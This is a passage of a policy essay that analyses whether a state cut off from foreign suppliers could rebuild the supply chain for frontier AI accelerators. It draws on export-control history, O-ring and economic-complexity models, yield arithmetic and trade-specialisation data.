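# Can a State Cut Off from Foreign Suppliers Build Frontier AI Chips?

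## How an AI accelerator is made and what isolated replication would mean

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Manufacturers sell it as a package containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with fast memory beside them. Companies install tens of thousands of these packages in data centres to train and run AI models. The supply chain for the best accelerators runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. At several points, only one firm or a handful can supply a particular product. Such a point is a chokepoint if a refusal to sell would stop production elsewhere.

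Since 2019 the United States and some of its allies have used chokepoints in the chip supply chain to hold back China's chip industry, and China has responded by trying to build the missing steps at home. Whether any state could finish that job alone matters for AI oversight as well as trade policy. Several proposals for international oversight would control who receives accelerators, which would bind a state only until it could make its own. If a determined government could rebuild the supply chain in five years, the chokepoints would constrain it for about that long, whereas a thirty-year rebuild would be slow enough for a treaty to rely on them.

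### From design to server

Nvidia's H200 is a useful example of an AI accelerator because the US and Chinese governments have spent much of the past year bargaining over it. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chip but owns no factory that could make it. Its engineers describe the circuit in code, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a layout of about 80 billion transistors and checks that a factory can produce it. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, are the leading suppliers of this software. Together with the British firm Arm, which licenses ready-made circuit blocks, they hold more than 60 per cent of the market for design software and 70 per cent of the market for blocks, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a survey for competition regulators.

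Fabrication starts from a wafer, a polished disc of very pure crystalline silicon 30 centimetres across. The leading wafer makers are Shin-Etsu and Sumco, both Japanese. Lithography machines print the pattern of one layer of the circuit onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The Dutch firm ASML leads in lithography, and the other two large makers are Nikon and Canon. Only ASML has ever sold the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest layers. Deposition machines lay down thin films of metal or insulator, and Applied Materials of California leads in making them. Etching machines cut the printed pattern into those films, and the leaders are Lam Research, also Californian, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Inspection machines measure the layers and look for defects, and KLA, a third Californian firm, leads in these.

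A wafer goes through this loop dozens of times, with more than a thousand operations over roughly three months. For the H200, all of this happens at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. According to the OECD, TSMC has over 60 per cent of the contract chipmaking market and about 90 per cent of its most advanced segment. TSMC's leadership claimed a 99 per cent share of AI accelerators in 2024.

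Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix of South Korea has more than half the market, ahead of Samsung and the American firm Micron. Advanced packaging, in which TSMC also leads, joins the logic die and six memory stacks on a shared silicon base. Testing machines run electrical patterns through the dies and the finished package to find faulty ones. The leading makers of these machines are Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States. Finally, a contract manufacturer mounts the packages in servers, typically eight to a server. The largest such manufacturer is Taiwan's Foxconn.

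Each of these leaders has suppliers too. ASML bought the company that makes its light sources and owns 24.9 per cent of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. A state copying ASML's machines would also have to copy Zeiss's work. A buyer also needs software to use the finished chip, and most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA. No state, including the United States, leads at every step.

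### What counts as replication

Isolated replication means that one state produces AI accelerators without foreign machines, parts, materials, software or services. China does not currently meet this standard, and it is not fully cut off from foreign suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), in September 2025 China could still obtain some advanced chips under licence, some equipment, older-generation technology, materials, and training for its staff. Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, had some of them made at TSMC by ordering through other design firms.

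A Chinese accelerator made on Dutch lithography machines doesn't prove that China could make one without them. Slow progress on a Chinese version of a tool that factories there can still buy abroad is also only weak evidence that China couldn't, because factory managers with a choice usually take the machine that works.

The answer also depends on the level of success required. A working prototype is one machine or chip that functions. Volume production means making thousands reliably. Parity means performance and cost near the world's best. Replication time is how long a cut-off state needs to reach a specified level, for a single step or for the whole chain.

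The gap between a prototype and volume production is easy to underrate, and a little arithmetic on yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, shows why. In the simplest model defects fall at random across the wafer, and the yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Take a good factory with D = 0.1. A phone chip of one square centimetre yields 90 per cent. The H200's logic die covers about 8.1 square centimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and yields 44 per cent. Now take a struggling factory with five times the defects. Its phone chip still yields 61 per cent, which is poor but enough to put phones in shops. Its H200-sized die yields 1.7 per cent. A wafer has room for about sixty such dies, so the good factory gets 26 or 27 working ones from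 each wafer and the struggling factory gets one.

That factory has a prototype but not an accelerator industry, so "infeasible" would be false of the first level and true of the second. Actual yields are somewhat higher than the formula predicts, because designers include spare blocks and switch off the faulty ones, or split the processor into smaller dies and join them in packaging. Splitting the processor shifts part of the burden from the wafer to the packaging line.

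Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* cites analysts who put usable output in China below 50 per cent, against 90 per cent or more at leading firms. At 50 per cent, each working chip uses 1.8 times as much wafer as at 90, which raises its cost. But it is hard to judge a factory's quality from a yield without the die area, since in the model above the same plant yields 90 per cent on one product and 44 per cent on another.

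Parity is harder for a different reason. The OECD notes that designers typically release new accelerators every one or two years, so a state that took six years to match the H200 would find it three to six generations old. For oversight, though, the threshold that matters is probably volume production, not parity. Developers train large models on many chips at once, so a government that can make enough mediocre accelerators, and pay for the electricity, can make up for part of the difference in quality with quantity.

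Broad claims about AI sovereignty tend to skip these distinctions. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call full-stack AI sovereignty "structurally infeasible for almost any country". Their claim covers far more than chips, from minerals and energy to models and skilled people, and they attach neither a level of success nor a date to it. The word "almost" also leaves room for exceptions, and the same report rates China a leader in every layer of the stack, including compute hardware (on the strength of its chip design). Brookings discloses that its donors include TSMC, Microsoft, Google and other firms with an interest in open supply chains, though it states that donations do not influence its findings. The general claim is plausible, but it does not settle whether one large,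 rich and motivated state could make accelerators in volume by, say, 2040.

### Who is building, and under what conditions

Replication time also depends on the builder's situation, and three situations need separate answers.

A state outside any agreement can build openly while others refuse to supply it. China is in this position. It can spend publicly, recruit abroad, buy whatever remains on sale and exploit leaks in the controls. Such leaks are common. In July 2025, for example, Cadence pleaded guilty over sales of design tools between 2015 and 2021 to a Chinese military university on an American blacklist.

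A state that has signed a treaty limiting accelerators might instead build them in secret. The engineering is the same, but the state also has to hide a large factory, its power supply, its chemical deliveries and several thousand staff who know what they are making, and it cannot advertise for experts. Unlike China, however, a treaty party in good standing may still be able to import tools and spare parts for its legitimate chip plants and divert some of them. A secret builder may therefore be less isolated than an open one until it is discovered.

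If the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan formed a bloc and pooled their production steps, they would have very little to replicate, because they already hold nearly all the leading positions in the chain. Any argument that the chain is too complex for one state does not apply to this bloc, and a treaty that relied on chokepoints would need other means to bind it. A bloc without a lithography maker, however, might have many members and still be hardly better off than its strongest member alone.

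Tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot get from documents or blueprints, is the hardest kind of knowledge to acquire under secrecy or isolation. When Intel moved a finished manufacturing process from its development plant to another of its factories, engineers at the new site used to make what they thought were improvements, and yields suffered. Intel responded with a rule called Copy Exactly, which required the receiving factory to reproduce everything that might affect the process, from the machines and their settings to the supply of water and gases, unless copying was physically impossible. Intel owned all the documents, employed the people who had written them and bought its machines from the same suppliers, but it still could not tell in advance which details mattered.

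A cut-off state starts from a much worse place. Even with a perfect set of stolen recipes, it would have to relearn the settings by trial and error on its own wafers, because its machines and materials would be different. Hiring experienced people shortens this relearning considerably, because they bring tacit knowledge with them. Liang Mong-song, who ran research at TSMC and later worked for Samsung, became joint chief executive of China's largest foundry, SMIC, in 2017. Such hiring is much harder for a state that has to keep its factory hidden than for one that builds in public.

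### Export controls since 2019

The export controls on China are the closest thing to a current test of cutting a state off from foreign suppliers. They have changed often, so any claim about their effect needs a date. Most of the American controls are issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports.

- 2019: Under American pressure, the Dutch government lets lapse ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China.
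- May 2020: BIS extends its rules to chips that any firm, anywhere, makes for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment. In December it restricts sales to SMIC of technology for the most advanced chips.
- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for the tools that make advanced chips. It also bars Americans from helping China's advanced factories.
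- 2023: Japan in July and the Netherlands in September start to license exports of their own advanced chipmaking tools. In October BIS tightens the chip rules to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had slowed down to fit under the 2022 limits.
- December 2024: BIS restricts sales of HBM and of advanced packaging tools to the whole of China, and adds 140 entities to its blacklist.
- 2025: BIS issues a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January, the AI Diffusion Rule, and abandons it in May. In the same month it demands licences for design software, then drops the demand in July after China resumes licensing exports of rare earth magnets.
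- January 2026: BIS moves chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as the law firm Pillsbury describes, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the American government.
- November 2026: A new rule requires licences for accelerators in data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at about 760 H200s. The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

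In late 2026 China still cannot buy EUV machines, but Chinese firms can formally apply for H200s, and Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation in the quarter to 25 October. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Nvidia has since halted shipments without explaining why, and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Part of China's isolation is therefore its own choice, made to push its companies towards domestic suppliers. HBM sold separately is still restricted, though every H200 that reaches China contains six stacks of it.

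The rules on chipmaking tools seem most likely to change next. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, mostly from older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that the controls only partly cover. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. One would ban sales of chips a generation ahead of the H200 for at least 18 months, and another would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported accelerators. The third, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's equipment and require firms such as ASML to seek American permission before servicing restricted machines already in China. As of 4 December, none of the three was law. The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act, which would cover immersion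 DUV machines and give allies 150 days to align their own controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, 2026).

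## What the O-ring and capability models predict

Two families of economic models describe products that need many things to go right at once. O-ring models start from the tasks inside a firm, and capability models start from the exports of whole countries. The claim that the AI chip supply chain is too complex for one state to rebuild usually rests, explicitly or not, on one of them. Both support the view that complexity is a barrier, but in their original forms neither predicts how long replication would take. The argument is weakest where it infers that rebuilding the supply chain is infeasible because it needs many capabilities.

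### Kremer's O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold weather made one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer considers a product that takes n tasks. A worker's skill at a task, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, once that worker has finished. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the job perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other five, or someone who always knocks 5 per cent off its value. Mistakes at different tasks are independent. Leaving out capital, which Kremer also includes, expected output is

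E(y) = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker when every task goes perfectly.

Because the model multiplies workers' skill levels together, small differences in skill produce large differences in output. If a product takes 100 tasks and every worker has a q of 0.99, it keeps 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of its potential value. At 0.95 it keeps about 0.6 per cent, roughly a sixtieth as much. A firm can't close the gap by hiring more people, because in the model two mediocre workers can't replace one good one.

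Chip factories show the same effect with smaller differences per operation. If losses are spread evenly over a thousand operations, the good factory's 44 per cent yield on H200-sized dies implies that each operation succeeds 99.92 per cent of the time, and the struggling factory's 1.7 per cent yield implies 99.60 per cent.

Weak steps also reduce the value of strong ones. Kremer considers an economy where everyone's skill halves at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 per cent, and so does the return on extra skill at every other task, so workers elsewhere have less reason to train. A country that trades can often buy from abroad what it does badly, so Kremer thinks trade restrictions, especially quantity limits, can paralyse production rather than just make it more expensive. His example is McDonald's in Russia, which could not buy good enough beef locally,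 was not allowed to import it, and so arranged its own beef production. This is isolated replication on a small scale. McDonald's got its beef, but a firm that takes over its suppliers' work also has more steps that can fail.

Kremer supports the model with broad facts that fit it. For example, rich countries specialise in complicated goods such as aircraft, and secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks. He concedes that each fact could have other causes. He also borrows evidence on textile mills, which bears more directly on chips. Early in the twentieth century, mills around the world used the same equipment, yet one New England worker did the work of 2.3 German workers or nearly six Japanese ones, so owning the machines was clearly not enough to match the most productive mills.

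Kremer's model gives the same result however a job is divided into tasks, as long as q is adjusted to match. He points out that a waiter can be treated as performing one task with a q of 0.97 or three tasks (taking the order, serving, collecting the bill) with a q of about 0.99 each. Risk rises when a product has more ways to go wrong, as a car has more than a bicycle. So the number of operations in a chip factory, about a thousand, is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, and doesn't by itself show that chips are a thousand times harder to make than something made in one operation.

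### Counting a country's capabilities

The second family of models applies similar logic to nations. Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009), in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, compare a country to a bucket of Lego pieces and a product to a Lego model, which a child can build only if the bucket holds every piece. The pieces are capabilities, such as skills, infrastructure and regulation, that a producer needs close at hand and cannot import. Nobody observes capabilities directly, but researchers can infer a good deal about them from the products each country makes.

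Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011), in *The Network Structure of Economic Output*, worked out the mathematics. Suppose that the world contains N capabilities, that a country holds each one with probability r, and that a product needs each one with probability q (which here has nothing to do with Kremer's q). A given capability blocks production only if the product needs it and the country lacks it, which happens with probability q(1 − r). It therefore causes no trouble with probability 1 − q(1 − r). If capabilities are independent, the probability that none of the N gets in the way is

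P = (1 − q(1 − r))^N

The same expression gives the share of all products that the country can make. If every product needs every capability, q equals 1 and the formula becomes r^N, which is Kremer's model with equal skill at every step, as Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025) note in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*.

To estimate N, r and q, Hausmann and Hidalgo used two sets of trade data, one covering 129 countries and 772 products and the other 232 countries and 5,109 products. They counted a country as making a product if the product's share of that country's exports was at least as large as its share of world trade, and repeated the analysis with a threshold half as high. They looked for values that reproduced three features of the data: the fraction of country-product pairs in which the country makes the product, the tendency of countries with many exports to export rarer products, and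 how often two products appear in the same country's exports. The best fits had 65 to 80 capabilities in the world, with r between 0.86 and 0.89 and q between 0.17 and 0.30. With those values, a typical country has nearly nine tenths of all capabilities, and an average product needs between 11 and 21 of them.

These estimates deserve some caution because the fitted model gives every country the same r, which makes countries far more alike than they are. Hausmann and Hidalgo got a much better match by giving each country its own r, though they acknowledge that so many extra parameters would improve almost any fit. The estimated number of capabilities also depends on the method. In *Economic Complexity Unfolded*, Utkovski, Pradier and colleagues (2017) applied a different statistical procedure to similar trade data and found 15 capabilities, plus one that all countries share. They use Malaysia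 to represent the electronics capability, which underlies exports such as car stereos and data-processing equipment. A category that broad barely separates assembling electronics from designing an AI accelerator.

### The quiescence trap

The formula implies that capabilities are worth little until a country has most of them. Hausmann and Hidalgo illustrate this with a world of 50 capabilities in which the average product needs 30. A country with five capabilities gains nothing from a sixth or seventh, and probably nothing from ten more, because it would still lack something for nearly every product. A country with 40 can use almost any new one immediately. They call the first country's position the quiescence trap, in which a country has no reason to acquire the capabilities that would, in sufficient number, make it rich.

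The table works the formula through with N = 70 and q = 0.30, close to the fit for the more detailed data.

| Capabilities held (of 70) | Products the country can make (of 5,109) | Extra products from one more capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 4 |
| 60 | 238 | 87 |
| 65 | 1,122 | 401 |
| 69 | 3,782 | 1,327 |

Any state that could seriously attempt to replicate the AI chip supply chain is near the bottom of this table, where the trap works in reverse because each gap the state fills makes hundreds of other products possible. Precision optics or ultra-pure chemicals could therefore pay for themselves even if the state never produced accelerators. Hausmann and Hidalgo argue that a "big push", in which a government supplies a missing capability, is least likely to work in the poorest countries, since they will lack many other capabilities too. By the same reasoning, it is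 most likely to work in a large industrial economy with a handful of gaps. The capability model can therefore be used to argue both for and against the durability of chokepoints.

The table counts products in general, but a state that wants accelerators needs to make one product in particular. A country with 69 of the 70 capabilities can make about three quarters of all products, but it cannot make a product that needs all 70.

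These numbers do not apply directly to an embargo, because the model defines capabilities as inputs that a country cannot import. Taiwan makes the world's best logic dies on Dutch lithography machines with German optics, and its inability to build either is not a gap in the model because it can buy them. A state that loses access to foreign suppliers must be able to make every machine, chemical and piece of software that it used to buy. Isolation therefore raises the number of capabilities that an accelerator requires, so the figure of 65 to 80, which comes from open trade, is too low for a closed economy. Estimating the right number requires examining the chip supply chain itself.

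### Where the models meet the export data

The two families of models predict different patterns of exports. Consider a grid that ranks countries down the side by how many products they export, and products along the top by how few countries export them. In Kremer's model, highly skilled countries pay high wages, so they cannot compete in simple goods and make only complicated ones. Each country exports goods within its own range of difficulty, and the filled cells form blocks along the diagonal. In the actual data they form a triangle, because countries that export rare products tend to export common ones as well. Hausmann and Hidalgo take this as evidence against the O-ring account of trade. They leave open why it happens, but guess that rich countries contain some firms productive enough to survive competition from cheaper labour.

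This conflict matters less for a cut-off state than it first appears. Kremer's blocks come from wages and prices, which determine what is profitable for a country to make when it can buy the rest. A government under embargo can choose to make things at a loss. So if a country exports no lithography machines, it has no commercial advantage in them. That is some evidence that it cannot make them, but it is not conclusive.

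The other conflict concerns the Economic Complexity Index, the best-known attempt to rank countries by capability from their exports. In the index, an economy's complexity is the average complexity of the products it specialises in, and a product's complexity is the average complexity of the economies that specialise in it, so the two are solved together. Specialisation is measured by revealed comparative advantage (RCA), a product's share of a country's exports divided by its share of world trade.

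Hidalgo and Stojkoski found that such an index cannot work if the production function is multiplicatively separable, meaning that output is a country term times a product term, Y = f(country) × g(product). A better country then makes more of everything in the same proportions. Every country therefore has the same export mix and every RCA equals 1, which leaves the index no differences to measure. The widely used Cobb-Douglas function has this problem.

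The O-ring model produces a pattern the index can detect if products differ in the number of tasks they require. In the simplest version, every product takes the same number of tasks, so output depends on the country alone and the model fails too. When the number varies, output is no longer separable into a country factor and a product factor, because the better country's advantage grows with the number of tasks. A country with a q of 0.99 outproduces one with a q of 0.95 by a factor of 1.5 on a ten-task product and by about 62 on a hundred-task one.

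Hidalgo and Stojkoski then use growth data to infer how production works. The index predicts economic growth, so real production is probably not separable. It also predicts growth better than a count of a country's products does. Under a pure threshold rule, where a country makes everything up to its level and nothing beyond, the index would add nothing to that count, so real production is probably not a pure threshold either. The strict form of the chokepoint argument, that taking away one input cuts output to zero, is a threshold claim. An inference from whole export baskets can't refute it for accelerators, but the success of complexity indices doesn't support it either.

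A high rank on the index also does not mean that a country could build frontier chips alone. In Hidalgo and Stojkoski's model, the economies with the most capability are somewhat less diversified than those just behind them, because they concentrate on demanding products. This fits the high scores of Singapore, Switzerland and Finland, which no one expects to rebuild the chip supply chain alone. The index recovers a country's average capability even when 60 per cent of the variation in the simulated capabilities is random, but an average cannot show which capability is missing. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) applies the approach to the goods that the World Trade Organization classes as AI-enabling, and describes export specialisation as indirect evidence of capability, which seems right.

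### From "many capabilities" to "infeasible"

Multiplying success rates makes sense for a wafer moving through a factory, where a bad etch at operation 700 can waste the previous 699 operations. It doesn't apply to a country learning to make the machines, because a failed prototype light source doesn't stop an existing etching machine from working, and engineers can build another light source.

Even within production, the work lost to mistakes depends on when they are caught and whether the failed task can be repeated. Kremer discusses a variant in which workers stop when they notice a mistake, as when Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if his assistants' work on the rest was acceptable. If a unit requires 100 tasks, each with a 95% chance of success, and nobody checks until the end, a factory must perform about 16,900 tasks for every good unit. If it throws a unit out at the first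 mistake, it needs about 3,400. If it can repeat the failed task without losing the earlier work, it needs about 105. Research and development is closest to the last case, since a failed attempt costs time and money but seldom destroys other teams' work.

A worked illustration, with invented numbers, shows what retries and parallel work do to replication time. Suppose that a state must master n steps, starts on all of them at once, and keeps trying at each until it succeeds. Suppose also that the time for each step follows an exponential distribution with mean T, which means that the chance of success in the coming year is the same however long the team has already been at it. While all n teams are working, the first success arrives after T/n on average. There are then n − 1 teams left, and the next success takes T/(n − 1), and so on down to the last team, which takes T. The expected wait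 for the whole set is

T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This comes to about 3.6T for 20 steps and 5.2T for 100. If each step takes five years on average, the state needs about 18 years for 20 steps, 26 for 100 and 37 for 1,000. Going from 20 steps to 1,000 only about doubles the wait, so on these assumptions the number of steps matters much less than the difficulty of a typical step.

The O-ring formula still applies, but each step's success rate now rises over time. By time t, each step is complete with probability 1 − e^(−t/T), and the whole chain is complete with that probability raised to the power n. After 3T, a state with 100 steps has finished 95 of them on average, but its chance of having finished them all is 0.6 per cent, which is Kremer's 0.95^100. That chance rises to 51 per cent after 5T and 91 per cent after 7T. An observer who called the project hopeless at 3T would be right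 that it was very unlikely to have succeeded yet, but would have about an even chance of being proved wrong by 5T. This is the main reason to distrust any argument that infers infeasibility directly from a low probability of success today.

However, the illustration is optimistic in several ways, including its assumption that the state can staff every step at once. If the state has enough experts for only ten teams, which move on to a new step as they finish, 100 steps take about 11.9T instead of 5.2T. Because of staffing alone, a small rich country could take much longer than a large one to solve the same technical problems.

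It also assumes that all the steps are equally hard. Hausmann and Hidalgo's model has the same weakness because it treats all capabilities alike. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) relaxes this assumption by giving each capability a complexity based on the average complexity of the products that use it. In the illustration, suppose 99 steps take a mean of one year each and one step takes a mean of 15. The expected wait is then about 16 years, so the 99 easy steps together add less than a year to the hard step's 15. If the chip supply chain looks like this, the case for lasting chokepoints depends on one or two very hard steps, and listing the others does little to strengthen it.

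Finally, an exponential distribution assumes that every step eventually succeeds, but someone who says that replication is infeasible may mean that at least one step never will. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of being permanently out of reach, the chance that all are within reach is 37 per cent. The calculation of waiting times cannot answer this objection because it assumes that every step succeeds, but evidence about the particular steps might.

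### When steps depend on one another

All of these models assume independence for convenience. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent, Hausmann and Hidalgo assume that capabilities are, and the illustration assumes that waiting times are. The assumption looks false in the trade data. Utkovski and colleagues find that capabilities cluster, so a country with one is likelier to have certain others and may be able to acquire them at fairly low cost. Hidalgo and Stojkoski similarly find that they can reproduce the overlap in countries' exports only if capabilities are substantially correlated across economies.

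Correlation of this kind helps the state. If 100 steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all of them work 0.6 per cent of the time. If the failures always coincide, all of them work 95 per cent of the time. Waiting times similarly range from 5.2T for independent steps to T for perfectly correlated ones. Reality is somewhere between, and a country that already makes good machine tools, lasers and vacuum pumps should be nearer the favourable end. But in Utkovski and colleagues' results, electronics and advanced chemicals are only weakly connected to the other capabilities, and an accelerator needs both. A common cause, such as a shortage of engineers who have run an advanced factory, can also delay many steps at once.

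Dependence between steps can also hurt, because changing one step may mean redoing another that was already finished. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which relies on the OECD here, chip design is hard to replace because software tools, libraries of circuit blocks, engineers' skills and the factory's process specifications have to qualify together. A state that switches to a domestic etching machine changes the process, and may then have to revise its design libraries. Intel had trouble moving a working process between two of its own factories even though the machines were identical. A state changing every machine at once would have a much harder task, and could spend years on integration after each part worked on its own.

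Some steps must also wait for others. Engineers can't properly test a light-sensitive coating without a lithography machine to expose it, and packaging workers can't practise until there are dies to package. If 100 steps fall into two successive stages of 50, the expected wait rises from 5.2T to 9.0T. With five stages of 20 it is 18T, or 90 years at five years a step. This dependence between steps looks like the best argument that complexity makes the project infeasible in practice, and it gets less attention than the number of suppliers.

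A state that still has imported lithography tools can overlap some of these stages, though. It can develop its own coatings and etching recipes on those tools while another team works on the domestic lithography machine. China can do this now, and so could a treaty party that diverted tools. A state with no foreign equipment has to take the stages in order. Export controls imposed after a country has stocked up on tools should therefore cause less delay than the same controls imposed earlier.

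### Substitution between inputs

The simplest form of substitution is a backup. Kremer notes that his main model does not cover tasks such as flying an airliner, where a second person can take over if the first fails. If two independent teams each have a 95 per cent chance of completing a step, at least one succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time. With two such teams on every step, 100 steps all succeed 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent with one team per step. In the waiting-time illustration, a second team on every step halves the expected wait.

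Unlike a firm, a government with enough money can back several rival firms at the same production step. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) points out that Kremer's function describes a firm, and extends it to whole economies by assuming that each activity contains many identical firms. Rivals are useful as backups only if they differ, because identical firms would fail together and the country needs just one to succeed. The benefit shrinks if the rivals share a weakness. For example, a second lithography project adds no protection if both projects depend on the same unobtainable lens.

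A state may also replace the missing input with a different one. Hidalgo and Stojkoski give a version of their formula in which other capabilities can partly stand in for an absent one. If a country has a 20 per cent chance of holding a necessary capability and a 90 per cent chance of holding another that does half its job, its effective chance rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 65 per cent. Hausmann and Hidalgo instead group capabilities until no member of one group can replace a member of another, and count each group as one capability. On that definition, the relevant capability is printing fine patterns, and owning an EUV machine is only one way of having it. Counting monopoly firms will therefore overstate the number of irreplaceable capabilities wherever a worse method exists.

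Worse methods reduce yield, and the O-ring formula gives a rough estimate of the loss. Factories without EUV can print some fine layers on older immersion DUV machines by splitting each layer into several exposures, which means more operations per wafer. Suppose, for illustration, that this adds 200 operations. With a success rate of 99.92 per cent per operation, the good factory loses about 15 per cent of the chips it would otherwise make. At 99.60 per cent, the struggling factory loses more than half.

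## What trade and market-concentration data show

Economists have recently measured the AI supply chain in two ways, by ranking countries on their exports of AI-related goods and by ranking steps in the chain on how few suppliers they have. China looks about as well equipped as any country in the export figures, though customs codes are too coarse to be sure of this. Market shares describe today's suppliers, not how long a new one would need, so several steps that look almost impossible to replace may not be.

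### How broad China's exports are

*Mapping AI Economic Complexity*, by researchers in Seoul and Chicago, applies the capability approach to 103 goods, using records of exports by 228 economies between 2007 and 2023. The goods come from a World Trade Organization (WTO) list that ranges from silicon and industrial gases to memory chips. They made up 12.4 per cent of world exports in 2023.

The researchers measure specialisation by revealed comparative advantage (RCA). If memory chips make up 3 per cent of a country's exports and 2 per cent of the world's, its RCA in them is 1.5. Any RCA above 1 counts as a specialisation, whether it is 1.1 or 40. Equivalently, a country specialises in a good if its share of the world market for that good exceeds its share of all world exports. China, the largest exporter, therefore needs a larger share of a good's world market than Finland does to count as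 specialised in it.

The index of current strength adds up the complexity scores, from 0 to 1, of the goods in which a country specialises. These scores come from the same kind of export patterns as the Economic Complexity Index. The final figure is how many standard deviations a country's total is above the average of 162 economies. The table's last column, on adjacent opportunities, uses the same scale.

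| Economy | Specialisations (of 103) | Average complexity of those goods | Current index | Adjacent opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 64 | 0.691 | 3.996 | 1.516 |
| China | 66 | 0.623 | 3.666 | 4.144 |
| Germany | 61 | 0.654 | 3.535 | 3.382 |
| United States | 53 | 0.656 | 2.991 | 1.918 |
| Taiwan | 52 | 0.666 | 2.977 | 0.836 |
| South Korea | 40 | 0.692 | 2.241 | 0.802 |
| Italy | 35 | 0.629 | 1.643 | 3.442 |

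Japan ranks first despite having fewer specialisations than China because its goods have higher complexity scores on average. Otherwise the complexity scores make little difference, since the totals correlate at 0.997 with a plain count of specialisations. China's total of 3.666 mostly reflects its 66 specialisations.

This ranking is a poor measure of countries' ability to make accelerators. Taiwan makes about nine tenths of the most advanced logic chips but ranks fifth, behind Germany. South Korea, home of the two largest HBM makers, specialises in only 40 of the goods. Both can specialise narrowly because they buy the other goods from abroad. Making a wider range of goods matters more under an embargo, and on this evidence China would start one with fewer gaps than Taiwan would.

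China may be able to make some of the 37 goods in which it does not specialise. If Chinese factories use nearly all the domestic output of a chemical, for example, China exports little of it, so China's revealed comparative advantage in that chemical is low. Specialisation doesn't guarantee quality either, because a country can specialise in a good by exporting large amounts of a cheap version.

### Which goods might come next

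The study also estimates how close each country is to the goods it lacks. Two goods are close if the same countries tend to specialise in both. Suppose 20 countries specialise in lenses, 10 in instruments for inspecting wafers, and 8 in both. Then 40 per cent of the lens specialists also specialise in the instruments, and 80 per cent of the instrument specialists also specialise in lenses. The proximity of the two goods is the lower figure, 0.4.

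Economists use a country's relatedness to missing goods to forecast which exports it will add, as *Across Time and (Product) Space* explains. Relatedness is the share of a good's total proximity to all other products that comes from products in which the country already specialises. South Korea's relatedness to optical instruments for inspecting semiconductors is 0.257. Economists reason that neighbouring goods draw on similar capabilities, although the data show only that the same countries export them.

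The index of adjacent opportunities multiplies relatedness by complexity for each missing good and averages the results. China leads with 4.144. Italy comes second despite having no leading-edge chip industry, which is a reason to question what the index measures. *Shooting High or Low* (2018) points to a likely cause: the range of relatedness values varies by country, and a diversified exporter is close to nearly everything. The paper therefore warns against comparing raw relatedness across countries, and instead compares each new export with the other options open to the same country. The size of China's export basket probably explains much of its lead.

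Multiplying by complexity causes another problem, because it makes a harder product count as a bigger opportunity. *Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development* (2025) found that complexity raises a country's estimated odds of entering a new product only when the product is already well related to the country's exports, and lowers them when relatedness is low. A difficult machine that is not closely related to a country's exports can therefore add to the country's score even though it is among the products the country is least likely to make.

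A test of the AI index against later outcomes compared averages for 2007–2011 with averages for 2019–2023 in 141 economies, allowing for initial income, overall complexity and the starting level of each outcome. Where early potential was 0.1 higher, the AI-enabling share of exports rose by about 1.6 percentage points more (p = 0.011). The estimates for the current index (p = 0.29) and the number of specialisations (p = 0.13) were also positive, but not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the number of specialisations, the same difference in early potential went with 1.6 extra goods, with a 95 per cent range of roughly minus 0.5 to 3.8.

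A country can raise its export share by selling more of what it already sells, but replication means making goods it did not make before. Of the three outcomes, the number of specialisations is the closest match to replication. The index may still predict that number, but this test is too noisy to show whether it does.

### What the customs codes hide

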